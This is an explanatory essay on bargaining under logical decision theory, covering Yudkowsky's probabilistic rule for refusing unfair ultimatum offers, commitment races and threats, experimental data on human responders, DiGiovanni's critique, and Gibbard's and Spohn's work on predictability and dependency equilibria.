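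*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a trial of the rule on an employer before a performance review. The author, who ran a risk analytics team, told the boss that the chance of staying with the company would be 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the author rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. This shows that a manager used to risk could understand the policy, but not that the policy changed the rating. The trial also depended on an announcement, not on the boss predicting how the author would reason, so it was closer to Schelling's tactics than to the LDT argument. The author didn't let the boss watch the die roll, so the boss had to trust that a bad roll would have led to a resignation.

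### Commitment races and threats

Another reader of the essay objected that announcing probabilities doesn't remove the advantage of committing first. The proposer could reply that it had settled on offering $2 before it knew whom it would be playing. The responder's probabilities could then no longer affect the offer, and the responder would have to decide whether to act on them anyway.

Yudkowsky argues that a responder's predicted behavior should shape the offers it receives. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. He thinks such races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to a counterpart that seems committed. If someone demanded $6 from him and threatened to leave both with nothing, he would offer $6 with slightly less than five-sixths probability. The other side could then do no better than demand $5, however early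 it committed.

If everyone replied like this, no one would gain by racing. Yudkowsky expects the correct version of the reasoning to apply to all cases, but he hasn't derived it. The reply also can't undo an existing commitment. An agent that has bound itself to demand $6, perhaps because it expected others to give in, will still demand it, and the two will fail to agree about one time in six.

Arbital applies the same idea to a game in which both agents still earn something if they disagree. Two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, without knowing when it will end. Over three rounds, each gets $6 if both always cooperate and $3 if both always defect. One agent sincerely believes that it deserves $7, which it can get by defecting in one round out of three while the other always cooperates, leaving the other with $4. The other thinks $6 each is fair, so it accepts the proposal with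 74% probability and otherwise always defects. The first agent then averages $5.96, slightly less than the $6 it would get if both always cooperated. The second averages $3.74, so discouraging the demand costs it 26 cents compared with always accepting.

Supporters of the rule later extended it to threats. The agent first works out a fair outcome. If the other side insists on something better for itself, the agent gives in as often as it can while keeping the other side's average below what the fair outcome would give it. Suppose that in a game of Chicken a crash is worth −100 to each driver, going straight while the other swerves is worth 5, swerving alone is worth −1, and both swerving is worth 0. The drivers could fairly toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each on average. Suppose instead that one driver commits to going straight. If the other swerves with probability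 p, the committed driver averages 5p − 100(1 − p), which is less than 2 as long as p is below about 97.1%. The other driver therefore swerves 97% of the time. Its average is about −4, compared with −1 if it always swerved and −100 if it never did.

This calculation requires the agent to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If it doesn't know, the advice is to refuse, or to give in so rarely that the threat couldn't be worth making. The agent also has to decide what counts as a threat. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying would usually want to even if no other tenant heard about it, because someone else will pay the rent. A policy of ignoring eviction warnings wouldn't stop the landlord from giving them, so a tenant who refused to pay would only lose the home.

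An agent also should not refuse bad terms that nobody chose. Yudkowsky gives the example of a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, which it would be silly to turn down. The case is different if someone designed a robot to reject anything under $9, because an agent that gave in to every such robot would give other agents a reason to rewrite themselves as equally simple programs. This advice gives others a reason to disguise demands as facts of nature, so an agent that follows it must be able to tell the two apart.

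The formula for LDT doesn't yet lead to this advice. Arbital shows this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player has a third option, called Nuke, that costs both players $100. A causal player moves first, and an LDT player sees the move and replies. The LDT player's best policy is to defect if the first player cooperates and to choose Nuke otherwise. The first player predicts this and cooperates, and the LDT player defects.

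A more sophisticated player than the causal one would examine the LDT player's choice of policy and choose Nuke unless that policy was to cooperate unconditionally. The LDT player would then get the best result from unconditional cooperation, so it would adopt that policy. According to Arbital, an LDT agent should refuse here, at least often enough to make the blackmail unprofitable, but the current formula has it surrender. Arbital calls how to derive refusal in general an open problem. An agent that simply applied the formula could exploit causal agents, but a cleverer agent could exploit it in the same way.

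### How human responders compare

Yudkowsky thinks that people play the ultimatum game more like LDT agents than like causal ones. He takes his acceptance rates from *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). Calvillo and Burgeno told 306 psychology students at a California university that 20 earlier participants had each made an offer from a $10 pot. Every student saw four offers of each amount from $1 to $5 and accepted or refused each one. The students also took a 17-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an intuitive but wrong answer. The high scorers in the table are the 96 students who answered at least five questions correctly, and Yudkowsky read their acceptance rates off a graph.

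| Offer | Acceptance under Yudkowsky's rule | Acceptance, all students | Proposer's expected gain | Acceptance, high scorers | Proposer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 62% | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 55% | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

A proposer facing students as a whole does best by offering $5, as under the rule, but below $4 the proposer's expected gain falls much faster than the rule requires. Yudkowsky suggests that people may be doing something like giving the proposer about as much, on average, as the proposer tried to give them. That fits the results for offers of $3 and $2 quite well. He thinks the extra harshness might be sensible when some people yield to low offers, since proposers would otherwise make low offers in the hope of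 meeting one of them.

The high scorers are too lenient for the rule to work. A proposer who offers them $4 averages $5.52, more than by offering $5. If they were trying to make unfair offers unprofitable, they failed at $4, the unfair offer closest to fair, and Yudkowsky says that 85% of proposers offer at least $4. Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014), in *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, also found leniency towards mildly unfair offers, but only in quick decisions. When they made responders wait up to 15 seconds, responders tended to refuse 60:40 splits they would otherwise have accepted. For 90:10 splits, the quick response was to refuse.

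Another experiment in the same paper by Calvillo and Burgeno suggests that the exact rates mean little. They showed 184 other students from the same pool a single offer of $2, and 54% accepted it, which is twice the rate in the larger experiment and not far from the 62% that Yudkowsky's rule gives. The students in the larger experiment saw $2 alongside offers of $4 and $5, which may have made it look worse. Both experiments paid only a random subset of the students according to their choices, and Calvillo and Burgeno note that people refuse hypothetical offers more often than real ones. These results are good evidence that low offers are risky, but they can't show how steeply the proposer's expected gain falls as offers get lower.

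Calvillo and Burgeno interpret refusals very differently from Yudkowsky. They found that students with higher reflection scores accepted more offers, and they take this as a sign that refusing is intuitive and accepting is the result of deliberation. The evidence is weak, because reflection explained only about 2% of the variation in responses, and high scorers also accepted fair offers more often, so they may just have understood the game better. Even if refusing is intuitive, it could still serve the purpose that the LDT analysis describes. Yudkowsky suggests that something like the LDT equilibrium may have evolved, and that people now follow it by instinct. If so, finding that anger makes people refuse low offers would be compatible with the theory, though refusals alone wouldn't be evidence for it.

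A more informative test changes what the proposer could have offered. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that responders refuse the same offer at different rates depending on which other offers were open to the proposer. Yudkowsky cites them as finding that people are much more likely to accept $2 if they know the proposer couldn't have offered more. People who simply disliked unequal outcomes would refuse equally often in both cases, whereas an LDT responder would accept the capped offer. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people respond to how the proposer chose as well as to the amount.

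But theories other than the LDT analysis also predict this. People may refuse because they resent a proposer who could have been fair and chose not to be, and they have nothing to resent if the proposer had no choice. In the working-paper version, Falk and colleagues report that models combining such judgements of intention with preferences about the distribution are consistent with the data. Those models don't require the responder to think about how its policy affects offers. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to vary whether the proposer could predict the responder's policy while keeping the proposer's options the same.

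Yamagishi, Horita, Mifune and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, found no correlation between refusing unfair offers and behaving more generously or cooperatively in other games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is a problem for the idea that refusals express a general preference for fairness. It is also slightly awkward for the LDT reading. According to Arbital, LDT agents should cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with someone who reasons very similarly, so if people refused unfair offers because they reasoned this way, they might be expected to cooperate too. However, LDT agents who doubt that they are alike may defect, so the lack of a correlation is only weak evidence against the LDT reading.

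Yudkowsky grants that human players don't know each other's algorithms, so a critic could say they shouldn't act like agents who do. He replies that they may have a good practical sense of the kinds of people they are likely to meet. That sense would have to be partly local. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares two groups of responders, one of them Kenyan farmers, almost half of whom refused offers of 30%. It concludes that the groups differed in their attitudes to fairness and their willingness to lose money to punish unfair behaviour. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found even wider variation among six language models acting as proposers, whose average offers ranged from 7.5% to 67.9% of the money, compared with slightly over 40% for people. Most of the models also changed their offers with the size of the sum, and all of them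 changed their offers depending on whether the players were humans or AIs.

Yudkowsky's rule works best when two agents have similar ideas of fairness. If a proposer thinks $2 is a fair offer and the responder thinks $5 is, the responder refuses 38% of the time. The rule removes any profit from pretending to think $2 is fair, but it doesn't change the mind of a proposer who really thinks so.

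## The view that no agent is guaranteed to determine the response

Disagreement about what is fair is only part of the difficulty. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that even if all agents who want a symmetric division would pick the same one, an agent can't be sure its counterpart will make a compatible demand.

DiGiovanni is responding to a common suggestion that bargainers should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair offers in proportion to how unfair they are. He calls this the Fair Policy, and Yudkowsky's acceptance rule is one version of it. DiGiovanni asks what would have to be true for the Fair Policy to solve bargaining among agents capable enough to bargain over high stakes. He requires it to work in virtually all cases, because he thinks requiring it to work in every case would be too strict.

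He thinks this would require either that virtually all of these agents adopt the Fair Policy, so that incompatible demands hardly ever arise, or that an agent's counterpart chooses its policy as a best response to the agent's. He finds neither assumption plausible.

### Why capable agents might bargain differently

Agents who could talk beforehand might agree to use the Fair Policy, but in a commitment race they commit before they can talk. DiGiovanni argues that nearly universal adoption would then require the agents to share a decision procedure, and each to reason that choosing the Fair Policy makes its counterparts choose it too. This is the logical dependence that LDT relies on. Two copies of one program with the same inputs would have it, since a copy that settles on $5 can be sure the other does the same. It is much less clear that two agents have it merely because both reason well.

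DiGiovanni expects very capable agents to end up with the same methods for many kinds of problem, because some methods work better than others. He gives several reasons why bargaining could be an exception. One is that agents may have to make important bargaining decisions before they are that capable, and a commitment race makes this more likely because it rewards deciding early. The agents he has in mind are AI systems, which could become powerful enough to have something to bargain over without being especially good at bargaining.

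Agents who accept the same decision theory may still model the situation differently, consider different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. Two LDT agents who agree on every principle could make different demands because one thinks that 1 counterpart in 200 yields and the other thinks that 1 in 20 does.

The third reason is that a bargaining method, unlike a method of multiplication, works better or worse depending on the counterparts it meets. An agent that has mostly dealt with yielding agents will have learned to demand $8, and one that has mostly dealt with agents who insist on $5 will have learned to demand $5. Both have learned the right lesson from their experience, but they will fail to agree if they meet. DiGiovanni adds that agents may also start with different expectations about whom they will face.

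DiGiovanni doubts that competition would make agents more alike by favouring those who follow LDT, because a causal agent that sees the advantage of some policy can visibly commit to it and get the same benefit. One reader objected that an agent that made all such commitments would in effect be an LDT agent, and would no longer have the bargaining problems DiGiovanni describes. DiGiovanni replied that competition favours agents whom others treat better after observing them, but not agents who behave as if they were being observed when they aren't.

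DiGiovanni is concerned with an agent that has had no chance to announce a policy. Its counterpart will choose a demand without seeing the agent's, and the agent's own values and beliefs make a high demand the better gamble. If the agent makes a fair demand anyway, it gives up expected gains without influencing anyone, unless the two decisions are linked. DiGiovanni doesn't think competition would favour making fair demands in this case, at least not strongly enough that nearly all agents would do so.

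### Why a counterpart might not adjust

If the counterpart best-responds to the Fair Policy, it demands $5. DiGiovanni points out that the agent using the policy doesn't always best-respond. When it learns that its counterpart has committed to demanding $8, it doesn't always accept the remaining $2, because always accepting would invite such commitments. The counterpart can reason the same way about the agent's commitment to $5, so the agent's reason for standing firm is also a reason to doubt that the counterpart will give way.

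A counterpart might prefer not to adjust because it can get more money that way. If it is known to adapt its demand to whatever policy it meets, agents who foresee this will insist on $5, so it gets $5. If it is known to demand $8 from everyone, agents who best-respond will yield, so it gets $8 from them. It loses money by refusing to adjust only when it meets agents who also refuse.

A counterpart could even copy the Fair Policy but treat a different share as fair. If a responder wants $8 and accepts an offer of $5 with a probability slightly below 40%, a proposer who offers $5 averages slightly less than the $2 it could keep by offering $8. This discourages offers of $5, just as Yudkowsky's rule discourages offers of $2. If this responder meets a proposer who is committed to an even split, each averages a little under $2, because each policy relies on the counterpart to best-respond and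 neither agent does.

The danger DiGiovanni describes comes from a counterpart that reasons only partly as the agent does. This counterpart also refuses to let its demand depend on the other side's, but it demands more than $5 because it expects many agents to comply. If the counterpart always reasoned as the agent does, the agent could safely demand $5, since the counterpart would do the same.

The same problem arises with threats. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an essay by Samin, applies Yudkowsky's rule to threats and concludes that threatening an LDT agent is never a good idea. A commenter who cites DiGiovanni replied that the target and the threatener seem to face the same choice, since the target can decide not to let threats change its behaviour and the threatener can decide to threaten whether or not the target will give in. The commenter allowed that some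 differences between them might favour the target, such as many targets possibly cooperating with each other, but thought that others might favour the threatener.

### Three claims about the Fair Policy

Three claims about the Fair Policy are easily confused: that it removes the incentive to make unfair demands, that it makes fair demands likely, and that it guarantees fair demands.

A proposer who knows it is facing Yudkowsky's rule averages about $4.98 by demanding $8 and gets $5 by demanding $5, whatever decision theory it follows, so it has no incentive to demand $8. This assumes that a refusal is final. A comment under Samin's essay considers a proposer who can try again. It first offers $1, which the responder accepts half the time, and offers $5 if refused. The proposer then averages $7 and the responder $3.

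The calculation also assumes that disagreement is as bad for the proposer as the responder thinks it is. If the proposer would get $1 from disagreement and the responder doesn't know this, demanding $8 earns the proposer about $5.35 on average, so the proposer again has an incentive to demand $8.

Whether fair demands are likely also depends on the proposer's beliefs. If a proposer doesn't know which policy it is facing, or has decided not to find out, its demand will depend on how common it thinks the Fair Policy is and how much it minds ending up with nothing. Samin makes a claim of this kind when he writes that the rule has helped people see why smart agents probably won't threaten each other.

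A guarantee would require that no capable counterpart could have beliefs, values or habits that led it to demand more than its fair share. DiGiovanni denies that there is such a guarantee. Someone can accept everything he says and still think that the Fair Policy removes the incentive for unfair demands whenever the other side can see the policy.

### How many yielding agents make a high demand pay

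The $5-or-$8 example can be used to calculate how much removing the incentive helps make fair demands likely. Suppose a proposer must demand either $5 or $8 without knowing whom it will face. Some responders are yielding agents, who accept the remaining $2, and the rest think $5 is fair. Everyone accepts an even split, so a demand for $5 always earns $5.

If every responder either yields or refuses all unfair offers, demanding $8 gains the proposer $3 when the responder yields and loses it $5 when the responder refuses. The demand is therefore profitable on average only if more than 62.5% of responders yield.

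If the others follow Yudkowsky's rule, the proposer still gains $3 from each yielding agent but loses only about 2.3 cents on average from each of the rest. One yielding agent offsets the losses from 128 others, so demanding $8 pays once roughly 0.8% of responders yield.

These "yielding agents" need not be weak or foolish, since any agent that best-responds to a fixed demand for $8 will accept $2. The calculation therefore also shows when refusing to adjust is profitable. A proposer that demands $8 from everyone loses about two cents on average against an agent using Yudkowsky's rule and gains $3 against one that yields. The proposer's expected payoff under the rule falls only slightly as its demand rises, so the rule penalizes stubbornness as lightly as honest disagreement.

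Yudkowsky works out a similar case with an offer of $3. Responders who follow a slightly harsher version of the rule accept it 70% of the time, so the proposer averages $4.90. Others, whom he calls doves, accept it 90% of the time, so the proposer averages $6.30. Compared with offering $5, the proposer loses an average of 10 cents on each responder in the first group and gains an average of $1.30 on each dove, so offering $3 pays if more than one responder in 14 is a dove.

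His remedy is for responders to reject low offers more often, and in the example even a small increase can help a lot. Under the exact formula, responders accept $3 about 71.2% of the time, and at that rate one dove in 78 would have been enough to make the low offer profitable. Cutting acceptance to 70% costs a responder, on average, less than four cents per $3 offer.

The next table applies the remedy to the demand for $8. The exponent comes from Yudkowsky's acceptance formula, and a higher exponent means more frequent refusals.

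| Reply to a demand for $8 | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Share of yielding agents above which the demand pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1.01 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 0.8% |
| Exponent 1.1 | 60% | $4.77 | $1.19 | 7.1% |
| Exponent 2 | 39% | $3.13 | $0.78 | 38.5% |
| Always refuse | 0% | $0 | $0 | 62.5% |

The first increase in harshness adds a lot of deterrence at little cost. Raising the exponent from 1.01 to 1.1 costs a responder about five cents when it meets a demand for $8, and the demand then pays only if at least about one responder in 14 yields, instead of one in 129. Further deterrence is expensive, and if more than 62.5% of responders yield, the demand is profitable however often the others refuse.

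Deterrence depends on how many responders the proposer thinks will yield. Responders who set their exponent at 1.1 because 2% of the population yields will still face demands for $8 from proposers who think 10% does. If proposers can't tell responders apart, a single responder can't do much about this, because proposers will respond to the population's average behavior. Harshness then becomes a collective-action problem among responders, because each bears the full cost of its own harsher refusals while all of them share the benefit.

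DiGiovanni makes the related point that intelligent agents can still end up in conflict that leaves both worse off than a deal would have, because an agent has to choose its demand before it knows how the other side will reply. Suppose 2% of responders yield and the rest follow Yudkowsky's rule. A proposer that demands $8 then averages about $5.04, four cents more than it would get by asking for $5, though it will sometimes get nothing and wish it had asked for less. Each responder who follows the rule averages $1.24, instead of the $5 it would get from an even split.

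### Replies from a reader, and what they leave open

The reader who raised the objection about commitments also argued that an agent can have good reasons to avoid high demands even if its decisions aren't logically linked to its counterpart's. The agent might know the counterpart's source code and so can simulate it refusing. Or it might expect, from experience or general reasoning, that most agents accept only roughly fair splits.

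DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities are important. On the first, he answered that an agent committed to a high demand can use the same reasoning. If a proposer should lower its demand because it can see that the responder will refuse, then a responder should also accept $2 because it can see that the proposer won't lower its demand. The two agents can learn what each will do by reading each other's code, but they can't learn from it which one should give way.

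On the second possibility, he answered that an agent might also expect some counterparts to be committed to high demands, which makes it risky to insist on a fair share against everyone. Against a counterpart whose demand is already fixed, the Fair Policy never earns more than yielding. If the counterpart demands $8, an agent following Yudkowsky's rule averages $1.24 and a yielding agent gets $2. If the counterpart demands $5, both get $5. The policy's advantage therefore comes entirely from changing what counterparts demand. It earns more than yielding only if it leads more than one in five of those who would otherwise have demanded $8 to demand $5 instead.

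One in five is not especially demanding, and the reader's replies give some reason to think the Fair Policy could reach it where counterparts can see or predict the policy. The replies don't support the stronger claim, which DiGiovanni set out to dispute, that agents capable of high-stakes bargaining would always avoid catastrophic conflict. He thinks establishing that claim would require showing that all such agents share a decision procedure and take their logical dependence into account.

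The two sides roughly agree about what is likely. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones, and he thinks evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetric divisions. He is less sure about agents with unusual values or expectations, who may think the possible gains are worth the risk. The symmetry argument shows that such an agent could have a reason not to adjust its demand, but it doesn't show how often that reason would outweigh others.

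## Whether my choice changes the other's response or only reveals it

According to the LDT view, an agent's unannounced policy can change what the counterpart demands if the counterpart works out how the agent reasons. Philosophers argued over a version of this idea before LDT existed. In 1992, *Philosophical Studies* published Edward McClennen's paper on rational play in games, with comments by Allan Gibbard.

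### Two readings of one sentence

McClennen was writing about ideal games, in which both players know that both are rational and know each other's options and preferences. He wrote in *Rational choice in the context of ideal games*, an earlier version of the paper, that in such games any conclusive reason one player has for a choice must also be accessible to the other. This seems to imply that whatever a rational player decides, the other will have foreseen it. Gibbard calls this assumption Mutual Predictability.

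McClennen (1992), in *The theory of rationality for ideal games*, rejected the assumption of Mutual Predictability. As Gibbard (1992) reports in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, McClennen argued that the assumption would justify judging each strategy by how well it would do if the other player had correctly foreseen it. A player who did this would act as if it moved first and the other player watched. In Chicken, each driver would go straight, expecting the other to foresee this and swerve, and they would crash.

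Gibbard agrees that this way of choosing is absurd but denies that it follows from Mutual Predictability. He distinguishes two readings of "if I choose A, the other expects A". On the reading he calls epistemic, the sentence states what a player can infer from learning that it will choose A. If the player is sure that it will choose rationally and that the other player has worked out the rational choice, it can infer that the other expects A. On the reading he calls subjunctive, the sentence is a claim about what would happen if the player chose A. This claim may be false even when the inference is sound. If the rational choice is B, the other player expects B, and a player who chose A would surprise the other.

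Arbital illustrates the same distinction with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot should accept that if Oswald didn't shoot him, somebody else did. It is a much bolder claim that if Oswald hadn't shot him, somebody else would have.

In Gibbard's own example, someone has won two prizes, worth $58 and $67, and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test with options from $110 to $130. The winner is slow at arithmetic but always right, so before doing the sum he can infer that if he is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130. He would rather have $130 than $125. But if he marked $130 for that reason, he would get nothing, because the total is $125 whatever he marks.

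An agent that demands $8 because "if I'm going to demand $8, the other expects it and will yield" is making the same mistake. Gibbard thinks the inference can legitimately be used to rule strategies out. If A were the rational choice, the other player would know this and play its best reply to A. If A is not the agent's best response to that reply, then A is not the rational choice.

This reasoning leads to what Gibbard calls the standard requirement on a rational strategy. He contrasts it with a "silly" requirement, which depends on the subjunctive reading. The table shows both requirements applied to the version of Chicken in which each agent either demands $8 or yields.

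| | Standard requirement | "Silly" requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **A strategy X must earn at least as much against the best reply to X as** | any alternative Y earns against the best reply to X | any alternative Y earns against the best reply to Y |
| **Demand $8** | Earns $8, and yielding would earn $5: passes | Earns $8, and yielding would earn $2: passes |
| **Yield** | Earns $2, and demanding $8 would earn $0: passes | Earns $2, and demanding $8 would earn $8: fails |

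The two requirements differ only in how the counterpart replies when the agent considers switching strategies. Under the standard requirement, the reply stays the same. Both strategies pass, so the requirement doesn't determine which driver should swerve. Under the other requirement, the reply changes to suit whatever the agent considers. Only demanding $8 passes, and two agents who follow this requirement get nothing.

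Gibbard also argues that a player's rationality reveals its choice only if there is just one rational choice. If the correct theory allows several, the other player may know the theory and the situation perfectly and still not know what the player will do. This matters for bargaining because the demand game has an equilibrium for every division of the $10, so even the first reading is doubtful there.

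### What could make the second reading true

The prize-winner can't change the total by marking a different answer because nobody used his answer to calculate it. Suppose instead that a sponsor had studied how he thinks, predicted which answer he would mark, and put that amount in an envelope. A supporter of LDT would say he should then mark $130.

Much of the dispute depends on how the counterpart forms its expectations. Gibbard's opponent calculates what is rational and assumes that the player will do it. Logical decision theorists are mostly interested in counterparts more like the sponsor, who work out what this particular agent will do.

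The simplest example is a counterpart that is a copy of the agent. If their shared program returned $8 instead of $5, both would demand $8. A counterpart that isn't a copy might simulate the agent by running its program, or prove from the code what the program will do. In both cases, a different output would have led to a different prediction, so the counterpart's reply depends on the program's output.

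A shared procedure is a weaker basis for the claim. Two agents with different programs may use the same steps to settle on a demand, but their demands are linked only to the extent that those steps determine them. If an agent reasons about fairness as its counterpart does and then arbitrarily adds a dollar, it can't assume that the counterpart will add one too.

Causal decision theorists reject the second reading even when the prediction is perfect. In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, an excellent predictor offers an agent a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box. The agent may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A causal agent takes both, because nothing it does now can change what is in the closed box. An LDT agent takes only the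 closed box, because if its procedure had chosen both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen that and left the closed box empty.

The two agents can agree on every fact about the predictor and still disagree about what to hold fixed when they imagine choosing differently. The causal agent holds the contents of the box fixed, while the LDT agent lets them vary and holds fixed the link between its decision procedure and the prediction. One-boxers usually leave with far more money. Arbital gives this as the argument for one-boxing, along with the reply that the predictor has merely chosen to reward irrational people.

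Supporters of LDT don't treat every correlation as something the agent can control. In an example on Arbital, a parasite makes people fonder of cats, so petting a cat is evidence that you have the parasite. If a vet has certified that the cat in front of you is free of it, you should still pet the cat, because you are already either infected or not, and the infection doesn't depend on anyone's prediction of what you will do.

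Two bargainers from the same town might both ask for half because that is the local custom. Each one's demand is then good evidence of the other's, but neither can change the other's demand by changing their own. If one of them decided to ask for $8, the other would still follow the custom, and the demands would clash.

Arbital's evidence that people reason alike comes from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, who invited 20 friends to play a multiplayer Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator would receive $3 from every other cooperator and nothing from defectors. A defector would receive $5 from every cooperator and $1 from every other defector. Hofstadter reminded his friends that they were all about equally bright. Five of the first seven to reply defected, and in the end 14 of the 20 did, which is nearly the same proportion.

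The early replies predicted the later ones well, but this is weak evidence that the players' choices were linked. Twenty people who chose independently, each with a 70% chance of defecting, would often produce a similar result. Cooperation would also have been worthwhile only if the link was strong. If the unlinked players cooperated 30% of the time, a player would have needed at least eight of the other 19 to make the same choice as that player, whichever it was.

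### Why proposer and responder need a shared policy

In the demand game, an agent facing an exact copy of itself should demand $5. The copy demands whatever the agent demands, so demanding more than $5 leaves both with nothing, and demanding less gets the agent no more than an even split would.

The ultimatum game is harder because the two agents face different choices. One makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses it, so they can't do the same thing. The mirror principle says that two people in the same decision situation will act in the same way. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, finds it hard to see how this principle would apply when the situation isn't symmetric.

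A proposer and a responder can share a policy that covers both roles, such as "as proposer, offer $5; as responder, refuse anything less". Arbital's formula allows this because the policy can take the agent's role as an input. If both run the same procedure, a proposer considering an offer of $3 can work out that it would refuse $3 as responder.

A shared policy doesn't have to lead to an even split. Suppose the two agents settle on one policy before a coin toss decides who proposes. If the policy is to offer $5 and refuse less, each gets $5. If it is to offer $1 and accept anything, each has an even chance of getting $9 or $1, which also averages $5. The average is $5 under every policy where the offer is accepted, because the two agents then receive $10 between them.

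Agents who care only about average winnings therefore have no reason to prefer the even split. If each extra dollar mattered less to them than the last, they would prefer the even split. For example, if they value each amount of money at its square root, the even split is worth about 2.24 to them, and an even chance of $9 or $1 is worth 2.

If the agents already know their roles and don't set that knowledge aside, they want different things from the policy they share. The proposer prefers "offer $1, accept anything", and the responder prefers "offer $9, refuse anything less". Their decisions are as closely linked as possible, but this doesn't settle whose preference the policy should satisfy.

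### When the dependence is only partial

Agents will rarely know they are facing an exact copy. Suppose an agent in the $5-or-$8 example thinks its counterpart will copy its policy with probability c. If the counterpart isn't a copy, it yields with probability 0.9 and insists on $5 with probability 0.1.

Insisting on $5 earns the agent $5 in every case. Demanding $8 earns nothing against a copy, nothing against a counterpart that insists on $5, and $8 against one that yields. Its average is therefore

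(1 − c) × 0.9 × $8 = $7.20 × (1 − c).

Demanding $8 averages more than $5 only if c, the chance of a copy, is below about 0.31. The average is $7.20 with no chance of a copy, $6.48 with a 10% chance, and $3.60 with a 50% chance.

The threshold falls as fewer of the counterparts that aren't copies yield. If all of them yield, $5 is the better demand when c, the chance of meeting a copy, is above 37.5%. If 80% yield, $5 is better when c is above about 22%. If 62.5% or fewer yield, demanding $8 is no better than demanding $5 even when there are no copies, as in the earlier calculation about responders who refuse all unfair offers. So a fairly modest amount of dependence can discourage high demands, even when nearly everyone else yields.

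This result relies on the second reading. Suppose c is 0.5 and a causal agent expects to demand $8. It infers that its counterpart will demand $8 half the time, yield 45% of the time and insist on $5 the remaining 5%. It compares its options against that fixed mixture. Demanding $8 averages $3.60, yielding averages $3.50 and insisting on $5 averages $2.50, so it demands $8. The LDT agent compares the same $3.60 with the $5 it would get if it and any copy both insisted on $5.

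In Gibbard's terms, demanding $8 is self-ratifying for the causal agent, meaning that it still looks best once the agent knows it will do it. But insisting on $5 is self-ratifying too. If the agent expects to insist, it infers that any copy will also insist, and it can't do better by demanding $8. A causal agent could therefore settle on either demand, depending on what it first expected to do.

Some decisions have no definite choice that is self-ratifying. Gibbard imagines a gene that makes smoking cause cancer and also makes people reckless enough to smoke. Someone who expects to smoke has reason to think they have the gene and should stop, while someone who expects to refrain has reason to think smoking would be safe. Gibbard uses the example to argue that these puzzles can arise whenever a choice is evidence about something it can't affect, not only in games against rational opponents.

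If the agent thinks c is 0.5 when c is really zero, it insists on $5 and loses an average of $2.20. If it makes the opposite mistake, it demands $8 and loses an average of $1.40. Two agents' decisions don't become linked just because both agents believe they are, so the agent needs evidence of how the counterpart decides, as well as what it believes.

The theory of rational choice doesn't supply a value for c. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Levi 1998) describes an argument by Kadane and Larkey that no standard of rationality determines what a player should expect of the others. How other players choose, and whether they are rational, are empirical questions. Kadane and Larkey noted that players who use all their evidence may not reach a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni's doubts that capable agents would share a decision procedure are, in effect, reasons to expect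 that c is often low.

Dependence can also encourage high demands. Suppose that, with probability c, the counterpart predicts the agent's policy and best-responds to it instead of copying it. A counterpart that does this gives in to a demand for $8, so demanding $8 earns an average of $8 × c + $7.20 × (1 − c), which rises with c. An agent that is sure it faces such a predictor should follow the requirement Gibbard calls silly. This is how Yudkowsky's LDT responder gets $9 from a causal proposer. The requirement fails when the counterpart follows it too.

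### Equilibria that allow for dependence

The philosopher Spohn developed the dependency equilibrium for players who think their choices may depend on each other. In this equilibrium, the probabilities a player gives to the other's actions can change with the action it considers taking itself, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they stay the same.

The definition starts with a probability for every pair of actions. Let p(k | i) be the probability that the other player takes action k, given that this player takes action i, and let u(i, k) be this player's payoff. The probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if every action i that this player might take satisfies

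Σ p(k | i) × u(i, k) ≥ Σ p(k | j) × u(j, k)

for every alternative j, with the sums running over the other player's actions, and if the same is true for the other player. A Nash equilibrium would use the same probabilities on both sides. If an action has no chance of being taken, p(k | j) is undefined, so Spohn works with a series of cases in which every action has some small probability and takes the limit.

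Spohn wanted to explain how cooperation could be rational in a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players face only once. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if each player thinks that, whichever choice it makes, the other will very probably make the same one. In Spohn's version of Chicken, both drivers get 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Both swerving is a dependency equilibrium and gives each driver 6, compared with about 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium where they choose at random.

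*Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus that develops the theory, applies it to a small ultimatum game in which the proposer can divide $4 evenly or try to keep $3. The paper treats the two players as choosing at the same time because it defines the equilibrium only for such games. With these payoffs, the even split is a dependency equilibrium if the proposer thinks that trying to keep $3 would be refused with a probability of at least one third.

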